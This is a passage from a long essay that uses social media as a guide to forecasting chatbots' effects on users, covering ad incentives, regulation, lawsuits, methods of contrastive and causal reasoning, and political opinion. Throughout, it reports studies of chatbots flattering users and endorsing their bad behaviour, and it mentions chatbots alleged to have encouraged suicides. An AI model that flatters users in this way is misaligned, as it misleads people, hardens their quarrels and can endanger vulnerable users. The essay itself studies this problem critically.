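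The comparison with feeds relied on an untested assumption that agreement hardens people's views. These experiments support that assumption, at least in the short term and in personal quarrels, but they didn't test whether months of flattery would harden someone's political views.

### Does it matter who pays?

In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (June 2026), William Brady and Eli Finkel of Northwestern University argue that the problem is the business model rather than the technology. They say Facebook never set out to divide Americans. To hold people's attention for advertisers, it replaced its newest-first feed in 2009 with one that ranked posts by popularity, which ended up rewarding outrage. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to push chatbots in a similar direction, towards longer conversations in which users enjoy hearing that their existing beliefs are right.

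OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that advertisers don't need to influence the answers, because a company that depends on engagement will make hundreds of small design decisions that encourage engagement, and people seldom come back to a product because it challenged them.

Advertising in chatbots has grown quickly. OpenAI introduced ads for ChatGPT's free users in February 2026. Annualized ad revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) passed $100 million within six weeks and reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer put annualized revenue at $3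 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure follows the Cyber Monday shopping peak, so it may not last. Brady and Finkel add that Google has told advertisers it plans to bring ads to Gemini in 2026, and that Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other platforms.

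*Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay published on Schneier on Security before ChatGPT had any ads, reasoned from social media that AI companies would face pressure to put ads in conversations, as Google and Meta had done with search results and feeds. It also warned that users wouldn't know whether a chatbot had recommended a product on its merits or because the manufacturer had paid. ChatGPT now has ads, though OpenAI denies that it recommends products because manufacturers have paid. It isn't very hard to predict that a popular free service will carry ads, but the essay shows that the comparison with social media can produce a correct forecast about companies.

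However, ads may give OpenAI different incentives than they give Facebook. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers the user's intent over several turns of a conversation and an auction then fills the ad space. OpenAI offers advertisers access to people who are comparing products and deciding what to buy, which is closer to advertising on a search engine than on a feed. Someone who spends five minutes choosing a mattress may bring in more ad revenue than someone who talks about a divorce for two hours, in which case OpenAI has less reason than Facebook to prolong every session. But OpenAI still gains when people bring all their questions to ChatGPT, and flattery makes them more willing to return.

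The usual reply to Brady and Finkel is that AI companies have customers besides advertisers. OpenAI lists advertising as one source of revenue alongside subscriptions, sales to businesses and fees from developers. A law firm that uses a model to check contracts loses money when the model approves a bad clause, and will pay more for a model that flags it. If such customers bring in enough revenue, the company has a strong reason to train its models to be accurate, and free users may benefit from the same training.

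This argument works better for businesses than for individual subscribers. A person who pays $20 a month for advice about her marriage can't easily check whether the advice was good, and may renew because she enjoys it. When OpenAI released the sycophantic update in April 2025, it had paying subscribers and no ads. Cheng and colleagues also found sycophancy in models that were free to download, which made up most of those they tested. The makers of these models earned nothing from keeping users in conversation with the downloaded copies.

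Brady and Finkel are therefore wrong to say that the technology isn't the issue, because training on approval produces flattery without any advertising. They could still be right that advertising will make it worse. To find out, researchers could give the same questions to models from different companies before and after some of them introduce ads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company introduces ads and its models go from endorsing 40% of bad behaviour to 48% in a year, while a company without ads goes from 40% to 43%. The estimated effect of advertising is

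(48 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 5 percentage points

As with the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, this comparison is valid only if the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. With so few AI companies, a single change in training methods could produce the same result.

Comparing countries with and without ads won't show whether ads make a model more flattering if people in every country talk to the same model. Ads reach countries at different times, and OpenAI added 26 at once in October 2026 (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*), but any extra flattery in a shared model will reach all countries together. The most direct evidence would come from the companies' own records. Their tests could show whether flattery raises advertising revenue more than it raises subscription renewals, and their launch documents could show what happens when a more engaging model is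 also less honest. Outsiders may see such records only if a court orders a company to hand them over.

### Companies, researchers and courts

Outsiders have this problem because AI companies hold the data, as social media companies did before them. Social media platforms that gave researchers access voluntarily could also withdraw it, and Belli saw several do so. He points out that the European Union's Digital Services Act has since given researchers who study social media a legal right to access, and he worked on that process in 2024. Researchers who study chatbots have no closely equivalent right. The main laws on testing AI, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, rely mostly on companies to assess themselves, and a company can define the harmful behaviour it tests for.

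Belli prefers the way Europe regulates food. The law defines what counts as safe, sellers are responsible for meeting it, and public authorities take samples to check. AI's effects are harder to test than food, since counting the bacteria in a cheese is easier than measuring how a year of a chatbot's flattery affects a marriage. But authorities could at least sample chatbots' replies, as Cheng and colleagues did.

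Evidence of a product's effects also tends to come after most people have adopted it. Braghieri and colleagues published their estimate of Facebook's effect on students 16 years after the site opened to the public. The experiments on flattery appeared sooner, a little over three years after ChatGPT's launch, but by August 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week. Orben found the same delay with radio and television, so the forecast that evidence on AI will also come late rests on several technologies. Mansfield and colleagues hope that better research methods will shorten the delay for AI.

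The courts were even slower to act. As Hopkins and colleagues note, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a social media addiction case in March 2026, more than two decades after Facebook opened. Social media companies now face thousands of lawsuits over harm to young users, according to Cai (2026) in *Ex-Google safety chief warns AI could harm children more than social media*. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, told Huamani and Ortutay that "we had it all backwards", because companies released a product to everyone before looking for harm.

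Legal action over AI is already moving faster than it did over social media. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (2026) describes parents who believe that chatbots encouraged their children to kill themselves. They are lobbying Congress and state legislatures alongside parents who blame social media for their children's deaths. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI have settled a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida teenager. Hopkins and colleagues stress that nobody has established a direct causal link in such cases, and a settlement doesn't establish one either.

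According to a Tech Policy Press article on what AI companies can learn from social media, one reason for the difference may be that Section 230 has shielded social media companies, while most legal experts expect no similar protection for text a chatbot writes. Someone who predicted that the first important AI cases would take twenty years to arrive, just because social media's did, would have overlooked this.

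Even so, forecasts about companies and regulators probably transfer better than forecasts about users' minds. Meta and Google run both social platforms and chatbots, so their past treatment of researchers is direct evidence of how they may behave now. Forecasts about companies can also need fewer assumptions. To predict that AI companies will limit outside access, we have to assume that they control the data and that openness could lose them money or embarrass them, and both are easy to check. Predicting that chatbots will make people more self-righteous takes five assumptions: that training produces flattery, that companies won't remove it, that users will believe it, that it will change how they treat others, and that the change will last. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the forecast would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being right. A forecast with two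 such assumptions would have a 64% chance.

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, makes a similar distinction in Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026). She says that "AI is not social media" because teenagers mainly use it for schoolwork, but she accepts the comparison between the companies, saying that hers wants to avoid the mistakes of those who came before. OpenAI has an obvious interest in distinguishing its product from social media, and outsiders will have trouble checking its promise to avoid those mistakes.

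Forecasts about institutions can also fail because people change the rules. Sarah Kreps expects American states to keep acting before Congress does, as they did with social media. Some AI bills to protect children have passed Senate subcommittees with support from both parties, but they still have far to go. If Congress passed a law giving researchers access to chatbot data, which Belli would welcome, his comparison would no longer be a good guide to what American companies will do.

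## How can the differences between two technologies be used to make predictions?

Contrastive reasoning means predicting from a specific difference between two cases and evidence of what that difference causes. For example, a forecaster could have expected lawsuits over chatbots to arrive sooner than those over social media because Section 230 probably doesn't cover what a chatbot writes.

A difference between two technologies helps us predict an effect only if we have evidence that the differing feature causes that effect. For example, chatbots stop after each reply, while social media feeds scroll endlessly. This matters to a forecast about teenagers' sleep only if endless scrolling keeps teenagers awake.

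### Explaining a contrast

When India has a famine, a farmer there may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for storing too little food. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that the two are answering different questions. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than last year. It can't explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought didn't, but the lack of stored food can. A cause usually explains a difference between two cases only if it is present in one and nothing like it is present in the other.

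Someone explaining why social media feeds and chatbots affect people differently can set aside what they have in common. For example, companies tune both to win users' approval, so that tuning alone can't explain why one might make students envy their classmates and the other might not.

Lipton modelled his account on the method of difference, one of four methods for finding causes that John Stuart Mill set out in his nineteenth-century book *A System of Logic*. Suppose Smith and Jones have the same medical history, except that only Smith had syphilis, and only Smith develops paresis, a disease of the brain. Syphilis is then probably a cause of paresis. Randomised experiments use the same idea.

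Mill used this method to look for the cause of a known difference in effects, but forecasters have to reason in the opposite direction. They know that chatbots differ from social media feeds and want to know whether the effects will differ too. This is harder because most differences, like the one between Smith's and Jones's surnames, have no effect on the outcome.

### The method step by step

A forecaster can reason from a difference in five steps:

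1. Match the parts of the two technologies that play the same role.
2. Choose one difference between matched parts.
3. Find independent evidence of what that difference causes.
4. Work out a prediction that conflicts with the one the analogy gives.
5. Test it.

The first step uses the same matching of roles that Gentner found in people's analogies. In *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (1994), Gentner and Markman showed that this matching also affects which differences people notice. They gave 32 students a page with 20 pairs of similar things and 20 pairs of dissimilar things, and five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could. The students wrote down a difference for about 11 of the similar pairs but only 6 of the dissimilar ones.

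Nearly all of the gap came from alignable differences, which are differences in something both items have. Hotels and motels both charge a price, for instance, but a hotel is more expensive. A nonalignable difference involves something with no counterpart in the other item. For example, people read magazines but don't read kittens. The students listed few nonalignable differences, and about the same number for both kinds of pair.

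So if someone can easily list ten differences between feeds and chatbots, this may be because the two are so similar. The experiment also suggests that forecasters will tend to miss features of one technology that have no counterpart in the other. A chatbot can write a student's essay and a feed can't do anything similar, which may be why a list of worries based on Instagram would leave out cognitive offloading. A forecaster can correct for this by choosing a broader category that applies to both products, such as "what the user stops doing".

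To illustrate the other steps, suppose a forecaster wants to know whether chatbots will lower students' mood, as Facebook did at American colleges. Facebook's content is posts by classmates, while a chatbot's is replies by a model. The forecaster picks one consequence of this difference, that chatbots don't show students how much fun their classmates are having.

The evidence for the third step comes from Braghieri and colleagues, who concluded that Facebook harmed students mainly through unfavourable comparisons. This evidence is indirect because they based their conclusion partly on which students suffered most, such as those living off campus. Evidence from outside social media would help, for example an experiment that showed people flattering or unflattering facts about their peers' lives.

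If Facebook lowered students' mood mainly by leading them to compare themselves with others, chatbots should lower it much less. Someone reasoning from the technologies' overall resemblance would predict a similar fall. To test the two predictions, researchers could randomly give some students a chatbot for a term and measure both their mood and how they think their social lives compare with other people's. If mood fell but students' view of their social lives stayed the same, chatbots would be doing harm in a way the forecaster hadn't considered.

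### The main differences between feeds and chatbots

In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), the communication researcher Ruth Appel compares generative AI with social media on 21 features. They share 12, including personalisation, recorded user data and algorithms that outsiders can't inspect, and differ on the other nine. For instance, a social media feed connects people to each other and keeps supplying content they haven't asked for, while a chatbot usually gives one reply and then waits. Appel concludes that for regulation, most of these differences are of degree, so lawmakers can learn from what happened with social media.

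This conclusion suits her subject, which is how companies decide what content to allow. Both kinds of company have to make such decisions, and critics have accused both of political bias. But we can learn little about effects on users from the tally of 12 to 9. Four of the nine differences are that chatbot users talk to the product itself, aren't connected to each other by it, take part in a dialogue, and can't send and receive at the same time. All four follow from the user talking to a machine. Counting them as one difference would change the tally to 12 to 6, even though chatbots would be the same.

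Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, compare social media feeds and chatbots stage by stage. Both observe what users do, infer something about them, adapt what they present, influence them and then update. A feed observes what users click and whom they follow, while a chatbot receives users' own accounts of their worries and plans and can ask for more. Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots could therefore influence people more tightly than feeds, because each reply can answer the user's latest objection. They present this as a hypothesis and don't claim to have measured it.

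The table below lists six differences that could matter to a forecast about users. The last column gives a change that could shrink each difference.

| Role | Social feed | Chatbot | What the difference could affect | What could shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Mostly other users | The model | Whether people compare themselves with others | More AI-written posts in feeds |
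| Audience | Other people see posts and react | Usually none | Whether people gain from outrage or showing off | Chatbots with group conversations |
| What the company optimises for | Mainly predicted engagement | A mixture of approval, accuracy and safety | How often users get pleasing but wrong answers | Advertising that rewards return visits |
| What the user stops doing | Mostly using other apps, perhaps sleeping | Searching, writing, asking other people | Which skills and relationships get less practice | Chatbots that make students do the work |
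| How many systems supply everyone | A few ranking algorithms, but millions of writers | A few models write most of the replies | Whether everyone meets the same errors and opinions | Wider use of models that people retrain |
| How fast the product changes | Formats last for years, though rankings change often | Companies release new models every few months | How long research findings stay useful | Slower progress in AI |

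The audience row is among the better supported. Li and colleagues report that William Brady and others found in 2021 that people who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage on social media were more likely to express it again. A private conversation with a chatbot has no crowd to give this feedback, so this process shouldn't operate there. Brady is also one of the two authors who expect AI to make polarisation worse, but they base that forecast on flattery and the business model, which need other evidence. The 2021 study also looked at what people wrote and didn't measure how angry they felt.

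Szczesny, in *LLMs Are Not Like Social Media*, draws a wider conclusion from the same row. Szczesny argues that social media amplifies how people feel about others because they perform for others there, and predicts that private conversations with a language model will amplify how people feel about themselves. The prediction is clear and conflicts with the analogy, but Szczesny gives no evidence for the third step, which is what private conversation does to people. The division also looks too neat. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery made people surer that they were right, which is a feeling about themselves, but also less willing to make peace with somebody else.

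Adrian Chan, who wrote a long essay on social media design in 2012, goes further in *Principles of Social Interaction Design, Revisited for AI* (2026) and denies that AI is a medium at all. Chan argues that "a medium carries" content, while AI makes it. Letters, television and Facebook carried something that existed apart from them, such as a friend's news, but a chatbot produces the message itself. This depends on how people use the chatbot, though, since one that finds a news article and quotes from it is also carrying something.

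Chan's second contrast, between attention without communication and communication without attention, is more useful for prediction. A Facebook like shows someone that another person noticed them, and almost nothing else. A chatbot may write them five sympathetic paragraphs although nobody has noticed them. If people value sympathy partly because somebody noticed them, a chatbot's sympathy should help them less than the same words from a friend. Information about train times should be equally useful from either.

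Researchers can test whether believing that a reply came from an AI changes its effect by keeping the reply the same and changing who people think wrote it. When Cheng and colleagues tested advice about quarrels this way, the AI label lowered people's trust in the advice but made no detectable difference to its influence. A difference between technologies may likewise affect how comforting a reply is without affecting how persuasive it is, so forecasters have to check each outcome separately.

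### Which differences will last?

A prediction based on a difference between two technologies is useful only while that difference lasts. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) offer a way to judge whether it will last. They note that people who call AI the new printing press rarely say which property they mean, such as the huge number of copies, the threat to established authorities or the speed of cultural change.

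One way to compare two technologies precisely is to describe each by its site, its governing logic and its mechanism. The site is the human activity that the technology changes. The telegraph had different effects at different sites. In news reporting, it shortened the delay between an event and the report, while in commodity markets it helped create modern financial speculation. The governing logic is the principle by which a technology organises the activity, and the mechanism is how it puts that principle into practice.

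Their main example is finding information. A book's index points to a page, a library catalogue to a book, and a search engine to a web address. These indexes use very different mechanisms, but they all point to a source, and the reader can follow the pointer and see who wrote it.

A language model infers its answer from patterns it learned across an enormous number of documents, instead of pointing to any one of them. When someone asks about a medicine's side effects, a search engine returns a list of places to read about them, while a language model writes a paragraph that may blend information from a medical journal and a forum post in the same confident style.

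Qadri and colleagues then separate structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. The printing press's ability to produce thousands of identical copies was structural, while its part in splitting the Catholic Church was contingent, because it depended on people translating religious works into everyday languages and on princes protecting the reformers.

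Qadri and colleagues classify the loss of provenance (the ability to trace a claim to its source) as a structural consequence of language models. Many chatbots now search for documents before answering and cite them in the answer. They reply that the user still reads the model's rewording instead of the source, so citations only partly restore provenance.

We can expect a structural consequence to last as long as its mechanism does, but to predict a contingent one we also have to predict what companies will choose. How much a chatbot flatters its users looks largely contingent, since OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update within days. If the loss of provenance is structural, chatbot users should remain worse than search engine users at saying where they learned something, even after several new generations of models. Researchers could test this by having one group answer questions with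 a chatbot and another answer the same questions with a search engine, then asking both groups for their sources.

We can't always tell from the framework which consequences are structural, as Qadri and colleagues admit. Outsiders can't see how a model reached its answer. This may be unavoidable in systems that learn from so much text, or it may be because companies haven't published their training data or invested enough in understanding their models. One remedy they propose is to limit models to searching and summarising fixed databases that people can audit. If a company could choose to do that, the loss of provenance is partly contingent as well. It may be better to ask how hard it would be to remove a difference than to classify every consequence as structural or contingent.

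### Comparing one stage at a time

The third step of the method seems circular. To know whether a difference matters, a forecaster would already need to know how chatbots affect people, which would leave nothing to forecast. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Biologists face the same problem when they use animals to predict what a chemical will do to people.

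Steel's example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons made by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but other factors could explain that link, and testing aflatoxins on people would be unethical. Researchers therefore had to decide whether people were more like rats or mice.

Researchers compared how rats, mice and people process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, while rats and people weren't. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. Rats were therefore the better guide to the poison's effects on people. Counting each animal's similarities to people would not have shown this, because rats and mice are alike in almost every respect other than their ability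 to make the poison harmless.

Steel calls this approach comparative process tracing. Researchers study the whole chain of causes in the source, then compare it with the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. They can often save work by checking a late stage. If an early difference would have to show up there, finding no difference means that any early one is unimportant.

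We can't yet observe what twenty years of chatbot use does to people, but within weeks we can measure the earlier steps that might lead to those effects. For example, a researcher who suspects that chatbots harm mood by keeping people awake could first record how long users sleep. If they sleep as long as before, the researcher doesn't need to investigate whether late-night conversations or notifications are more likely to keep them up. Chatbots could still harm mood in other ways.

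Trott warns that this approach may work less well in the social sciences, where causes are harder to isolate and the system itself can change. He cites Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners then had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. They also stopped holding the feasts and paying the bonuses that had kept workers loyal. Someone who understood the village perfectly before the project could still have failed to predict this. Chatbots may similarly change how people deal with each other once most people use them, which would make forecasts based on a few weeks of individual use less reliable.

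### Putting numbers on the differences

Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out exact rules for carrying a result from one setting to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, begin with an experiment in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. Their formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

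Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment and z is an age group. The term do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment, as in an experiment, instead of letting people choose it. The star marks New York. The formula multiplies the chance of the outcome in each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population and adds up the results.

Suppose people in an experiment give up Instagram for a month, and 70% of those under 25 then sleep well, compared with 40% of older people. If half the people in Los Angeles are under 25, the overall figure there is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55%. If a fifth of New Yorkers are under 25, the prediction for New York is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

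This is correct only if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. Researchers also need to know why the cities differ. Suppose they had recorded people's language skills as a stand-in for age, and found higher skills in New York. If New Yorkers learn languages younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment, so adjusting it with the formula would give the wrong answer.

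Drug researchers now use methods of this kind. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) gives principles for them, which the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology endorsed. But the formula applies to one treatment in two populations. Feeds and chatbots are two treatments, often in the same population, since many people use both. Adjusting for population differences such as age doesn't account for the differences between the technologies.

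For two technologies, we need to add up the intermediate steps through which each one affects people, called mediators. A simple version is

predicted effect of chatbots = Σ_k a\*_k × b_k

Here a\*_k is how much chatbot use changes mediator k, and b_k is how much that mediator changes the outcome. The formula for feeds replaces a\*_k with a_k, which is how much feeds change the mediator. The figures in the table below are invented and are in standard deviations. Feeds lower mood by making people compare themselves with others and by making them sleep less. Chatbots cause a tenth as much comparison and half as much sleep loss.

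| Mediator | Change due to feeds (a) | Effect on mood (b) | Feeds' effect on mood (a × b) | Change due to chatbots (a\*) | Chatbots' effect on mood (a\* × b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with others | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.008 |
| Lost sleep | 0.16 | −0.25 | −0.04 | 0.08 | −0.020 |
| Total | | | −0.12 | | −0.028 |

Someone relying on overall resemblance would predict that chatbots lower mood by about 0.12 standard deviations, as feeds do. The sum gives a predicted fall of 0.028, less than a quarter as much. Most of that fall would come from lost sleep, whereas most of the damage from feeds came from social comparison.

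However, chatbots may also affect mood in ways that feeds don't. If frequent encouragement raised mood by 0.05, the total effect would be a slight improvement of 0.022. If people saw less of their friends because they had a chatbot to talk to, and this lowered mood by 0.10, the total would be a fall of 0.128, slightly worse than for feeds. So until someone has measured the new channel, we can't use the formula to predict even whether chatbots improve or worsen mood. Researchers can still use it to look for that channel. If an experiment found that chatbots lowered mood by 0.10, and comparison and sleep explained only 0.028 of this, researchers would still have to explain the other 0.072.

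The formula relies on four assumptions:

- **Effects are linear.** Losing two hours of sleep does exactly twice as much damage as losing one. In reality the second hour may do more.
- **Mediators don't interact.** Comparison hurts a tired person no more than a rested one.
- **The list of mediators is complete.** The new channel in the example already breaks this assumption.
- **Each mediator has the same effect in both cases.** An hour of sleep lost to strangers' videos harms mood as much as an hour lost to a conversation about a parent's death.

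The last assumption is probably the hardest to check. A mediator that predicts an outcome well under one set of conditions may predict it less well under another. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar problem with medical tests. Researchers may find that a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease, and use cholesterol as a quicker measure of whether the drug works. If other companies then start selling products that lower cholesterol directly, the population changes and researchers have to recalculate the original drug's effect.

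Measuring b_k is also hard. Researchers can randomly assign people to use an app, but this doesn't randomly assign them to lose sleep. The users who stay up latest may already be the unhappiest, so comparing them with users who sleep well would exaggerate the effect of sleep. Experiments that change people's sleep directly would give better evidence, even if they don't involve phones.

### How differences can mislead

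People can pick differences to suit a conclusion as easily as similarities, because both are plentiful. Gentner and Markman note that almost any property of two dissimilar things is a difference between them. The same difference can also support opposite forecasts. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so nobody rewards the user for being hostile, which suggests that chatbots will make people calmer. But nobody else is there to tell the user that they are wrong, which suggests that chatbots will make people more stubborn. Both arguments sound reasonable, so choosing between them requires evidence about how privacy affects people.

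Forecasters can make it harder to fool themselves by writing down a prediction, and what result would count against it, before anyone runs the test. "AI is more personal than social media" is too vague for this, because almost any result would fit it.

The two technologies also differ in many ways. Lipton concedes that real cases seldom have just one causal difference between them, and that his account doesn't yet explain how to handle several. Mill similarly admitted that he had first described his methods as if every effect had only one cause and never mixed with the effects of other causes.

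Even a perfect experiment that randomly assigned people to a feed or a chatbot would have this problem. If each of the six differences in the earlier table had only two settings, such as an audience or no audience, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible products, and the experiment would compare only two. If the chatbot group ended up happier, the reason could be the missing audience, the missing classmates or any combination of the six differences.

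Companies can also remove a difference between two technologies by redesigning a product. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) studied reactions to Social.AI, a social platform where AI agents respond to the user's posts. Like social media, it gives users an audience, but one made up entirely of AI agents. Some commenters found the replies encouraging, and others called the platform addictive. A forecast that AI will never reward people for showing off, because its users have no audience, may not apply to Social.AI.

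Feeds are changing too, and the more of their posts AI writes, the less they differ from chatbots in who supplies the content. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports a link that, if causal, gives users a reason to let AI write more of their posts. It may not be causal, since people who already post a lot may also be the first to try AI tools. boyd (2026) remarks in *Where Has Social Media Gone?* that her students have never known social media without recommended content. For them, the contrast between friends' posts and material picked by a machine was out of date before chatbots arrived.

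Some differences disappear within a couple of years. In 2024 Appel wrote that social media companies mostly relied on advertising while the leading AI companies leaned towards subscriptions, but ChatGPT now has ads. Even conversation is a design choice, and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for more focus on AI systems that people don't talk to. A forecast should therefore cover a specific kind of product, such as a private chatbot without ads, rather than AI in general.

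### Changing one feature within AI

The best way around most of these problems is to compare AI systems with each other. Lipton points out that scientists who compare two cases would rather compare one case with itself. They want to know what would have been different about Smith if he hadn't developed paresis, and Jones, who didn't develop it, is only a substitute. A second copy of the same chatbot with one feature changed is a much better substitute than a social media feed, which differs from the chatbot in many ways.

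Li and colleagues recommend experiments that change a single feature, such as how a chatbot responds or what it remembers, and keep the others similar. Cheng and colleagues had already varied a chatbot's tone in this way and detected no difference in how much its advice influenced people. A forecast that chatbots mislead people mainly by sounding friendly therefore looks doubtful.

Researchers comparing two technologies can easily change more than one feature by accident. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared chatbots that people use through an ordinary app with the same companies' models reached through an API, the connection that programmers use. It found that the two differed in how often they protected a user's self-image when criticism was called for. Existing findings may therefore not apply to the apps, because a review of 113 studies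 of sycophancy found that 96% had tested models mainly through APIs, which few ordinary users see. An app may add hidden instructions, memory and other settings, and the comparison doesn't show which of these is responsible for the difference. Researchers would next have to change them one at a time.

They can also change two features together on purpose, which tests whether mediators interact. Suppose that researchers divide volunteers into four groups, whose chatbots have memory, flattery, both or neither. With invented numbers, memory alone leaves people's certainty that they are right unchanged, flattery alone raises it by 0.2 standard deviations, and the two together raise it by 0.5. The interaction is

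0.5 − 0.2 − 0 = 0.3 standard deviations

Memory would then be harmful in a flattering chatbot but not in an honest one. Someone who studied each feature separately and added the results would have predicted 0.2, less than half the combined effect.

Evidence from social media can still help researchers choose which features to test. Testing all 64 products would be too expensive, and the evidence about feeds suggests starting with comparison, audiences and rewards for approval. Researchers could run some of these tests by adding the missing feature to a chatbot. For example, they could let half of a group see and like each other's conversations, then check whether those people start to write more angrily.

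Experiments on individuals can't test every row of the table, however. If most people in a country get answers from a few models, the effects may depend on everyone hearing similar things. Switching one volunteer to a different chatbot wouldn't change what everyone else hears, so researchers would have to compare whole schools, towns or countries that rely on different models, or look at earlier periods when almost everyone got their news from a few newspapers and broadcasters.

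## Will AI divide public opinion as social media is said to have done?

People who forecast AI's effect on public opinion disagree mainly about whether a chatbot is more like a social feed or the television news of the 1960s. Those who liken chatbots to feeds expect more polarisation and more false beliefs. In *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy*, Haidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expected AI to add to the damage Haidt thinks feeds have done. Brady and Finkel expect chatbots to divide people by flattering them. Levitz's Vox article, which Mewayz's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* reprints, also mentions the fear that extremists will use automated film-making to flood the internet with propaganda.

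AI could make social media worse by making propaganda easier to produce, since most of it would reach people through their feeds. This could happen even if chatbots calmed the people who talk to them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that the extra propaganda is unlikely to change much, because most people follow little political news and AI will probably reinforce their habits. Forecasts about the effects of chatbots themselves conflict more directly.

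### Television or the printing press?

In *Pro-social media*, the former Vox writer Dylan Matthews calls a medium diverging if it pushes people's views of reality apart, usually by giving them more varied accounts than before, and converging if it draws those views together. His older example of a diverging medium is the printing press. Scholars with printed books could compare texts that a twelfth-century monk would never have seen side by side, and they noticed how often the old authorities contradicted each other. American network television was converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. With so few competitors, no network had much to gain by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources.

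Matthews likens chatbots to television because a language model, unlike a feed, behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context. He noticed this in a thread on X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. People asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into X, whether a video showed her trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that it didn't, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that rival chatbots gave similar answers.

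The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* explains why the models are so alike. Only a few companies can afford to train the best ones. They hire from the same few thousand researchers and use much of the same text. Newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of that text than of the internet as a whole. The companies then train the models further to stay close to mainstream expert opinion.

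Past media are hard to sort into those that united people and those that divided them. The Argument points out that the printing press also spread a single standard of English and helped governments keep central records. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, groups radio with television as a medium that favoured elites. J.W. Brewer, a reader of Language Log, objected that American radio served many minority tastes because a station was cheap to run. In Britain, only the BBC could legally run one until the 1970s. Radio's effects therefore depended on how many organisations could broadcast. If the same is true of AI, chatbots will draw people together only while a few similar models supply most of the answers.

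### Williams's forecast

Even if people converge as Matthews argues, they could all come to believe the same falsehood. In a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, Dan Williams says he thinks language models will pull people towards expert opinion. One reason he gives, in a passage Roper quotes, is that a company promising everyone expert-level intelligence has a commercial incentive to avoid partisan or false answers, and runs legal and reputational risks if its models give them.

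Williams also expects chatbots to persuade people better than human experts do. According to the news site Hvylya, he argues that a chatbot can politely and tirelessly answer a person's particular doubt about vaccines. A doctor who tries to correct a patient may sound condescending, and the patient may then resist the correction to keep some dignity.

He calls the thesis "highly speculative" and, according to Hvylya, says he believes it mostly because of his own experience with language models. He expects an effect only "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in media.

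Matthews and Williams each rely on a different contrast between AI and social media. Matthews relies on one system answering everyone the same way. Williams relies on AI companies losing customers when their product is wrong, which seldom happens to companies that rank other people's posts. Either difference could disappear while the other remained. Chatbots will also change public opinion as both men expect only if people ask them about politics and believe the replies.

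### Do people with different politics get the same answers?

Burn-Murdoch tested what chatbots tell people. He had each chatbot discuss 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, several times each with simulated users. According to Hvylya, half of these users revealed nothing about their politics, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch also used YouGov polling to match the simulated users to the chatbots that people with their politics tend to choose.

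On average, Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. All four chatbots moved hardliners on both sides away from their starting positions, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism. These theories are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

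Whether this would shrink political divisions depends on who uses which chatbot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that views run from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right, that Grok argues for 6 and GPT for 4, and that a year of conversations moves each user a tenth of the way:

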